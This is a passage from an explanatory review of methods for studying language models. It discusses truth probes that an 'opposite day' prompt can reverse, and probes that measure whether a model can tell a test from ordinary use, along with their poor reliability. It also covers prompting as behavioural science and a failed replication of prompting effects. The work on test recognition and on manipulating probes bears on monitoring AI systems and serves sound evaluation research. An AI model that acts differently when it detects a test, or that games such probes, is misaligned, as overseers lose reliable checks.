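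A name in a prompt also influences a model less than a set of examples does. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. This prompt reversed the model's output, and it also made false answers to new questions look more factual than true ones along the same direction.

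Training the probe on opposite-day prompts as well made it more robust, and its readings for basic science then held up in long conversations. But its readings for questions about the conversation's subject could still reverse, as they did for questions about the model's own experience after a conversation in which it appeared to claim consciousness. Stories on similar themes, clearly presented as fiction, had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the changes reflect the role the model is playing. If so, a probe can't serve as an independent check when a tester suspects that the examples have created a persona.

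A probe's direction also depends on the prompts used to build it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, August 2026) examines probes for whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers build these probes by subtracting a model's average activations on ordinary prompts from its average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and paired every test version with every ordinary one, keeping the task text identical across all 36 pairs.

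Two directions built from the same pair of prompts, but from different halves of the questions, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For directions built from different pairs, the similarity was 0.37. Across four Qwen2.5 models, larger models scored higher with 21 of the pairs and lower with the other 15. Two earlier studies had conflicting results on whether such scores rise with model size, and Noël's range of results included both.

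Only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores came from differences between the models. To work out how many prompts a sound comparison would need, Noël used a measure of reliability that runs from 0 to 1:

```
reliability = M ÷ [ M + MP/k + MQ/n + R/(k × n) ]
```

M is the variance between models, MP and MQ are the variances of the model-by-prompt and model-by-question interactions, and R is the remaining variance. There are k prompt pairs and n blocks of questions. With one prompt pair and one block, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited questions would raise it only to 0.021, and unlimited prompt pairs to 0.541. If models differ as much as published scores imply, about nine prompt pairs would raise reliability to the conventional target of 0.80.

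These figures rest on four models from one family, which may not differ much in this respect. The same general pattern held in two other families, but the reliability of a single prompt pair ranged up to 0.263. Noël also ran a version of the shuffled-label control, randomly swapping the activations' labels when building the direction. The resulting meaningless directions still reached 70 to 116 per cent of the scores published in one of the earlier studies. Noël concludes that scores from a single prompt can't show which models are better at recognising tests, not that models can't recognise them. Activations are worth measuring, but like written answers, they need several prompts and a shuffled control.

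### Prompting as a science

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025), Holtzman and Tan defend studying models through prompts as a behavioural science. They compare a language model to an unfamiliar organism and argue that prompting has uncovered abilities that nobody would have known to look for. One of their examples, from McCoy and colleagues, uses ciphers that shift each letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, much better than other shifts. This comparison has the form of a good control because the task is the same every time, so the difference in performance points to what the model saw in training.

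Holtzman and Tan address the objection that researchers can hunt for a flattering prompt. They argue that only a model combined with a prompt and a way of picking tokens can answer questions, so if a better prompt gives a better result, the combination has that ability. This is a fair answer for someone building a product, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model contributed, since a prompt that includes the answers also makes a very capable combination. Their reply about prompt sensitivity is more useful here. They treat a change in the output after a small change in the prompt as evidence about what the model infers from its input, which is how the label and framing experiments use it.

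The record of published prompting effects is less encouraging. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, retested five of them on six chat models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They used 750 reasoning questions that they had checked by hand, because many benchmark questions turned out to be faulty:

| Change to the prompt | Original finding | Result of the retest |
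|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy up by about 36 per cent on average | No overall change |
| Telling the model that it is an expert | Better answers 48.5 per cent of the time | Accuracy up by 1 per cent, not significant |
| Describing the user as uneducated | Less accurate answers | No significant difference |
| Adding an emotional appeal | "Relative performance improvement of 115%" | Accuracy up by 1 per cent, not significant |
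| Repeating the question | Accuracy up by 2.5 to 2.9 per cent | Significant gains for the two Llama 3 models only |

Vaugrante and colleagues used different models and questions from the original studies, so the original findings may have been true of the models of their time. Newer chat models often reason step by step without being told to, so the instruction adds little. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 often didn't reason this way by default and gained nothing either. The retest could also have missed moderate effects in individual cases, because each benchmark had only 150 questions. A gain of 8.67 points for one model was not statistically significant. The overall averages, which rest on 4,500 answers per condition, do rule out gains anywhere near as large as the original ones.

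Holtzman and Tan mainly defend discovery, for which trying many prompts and keeping the interesting result is a sensible method. The retest concerns confirmation, which needs new questions and prompts that nobody has selected for their results. The original study of emotional appeals lacked that second step. It tried 11 phrases and highlighted the gains from the best one. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the study's figures over all 11, the improvement was 2.58 per cent.
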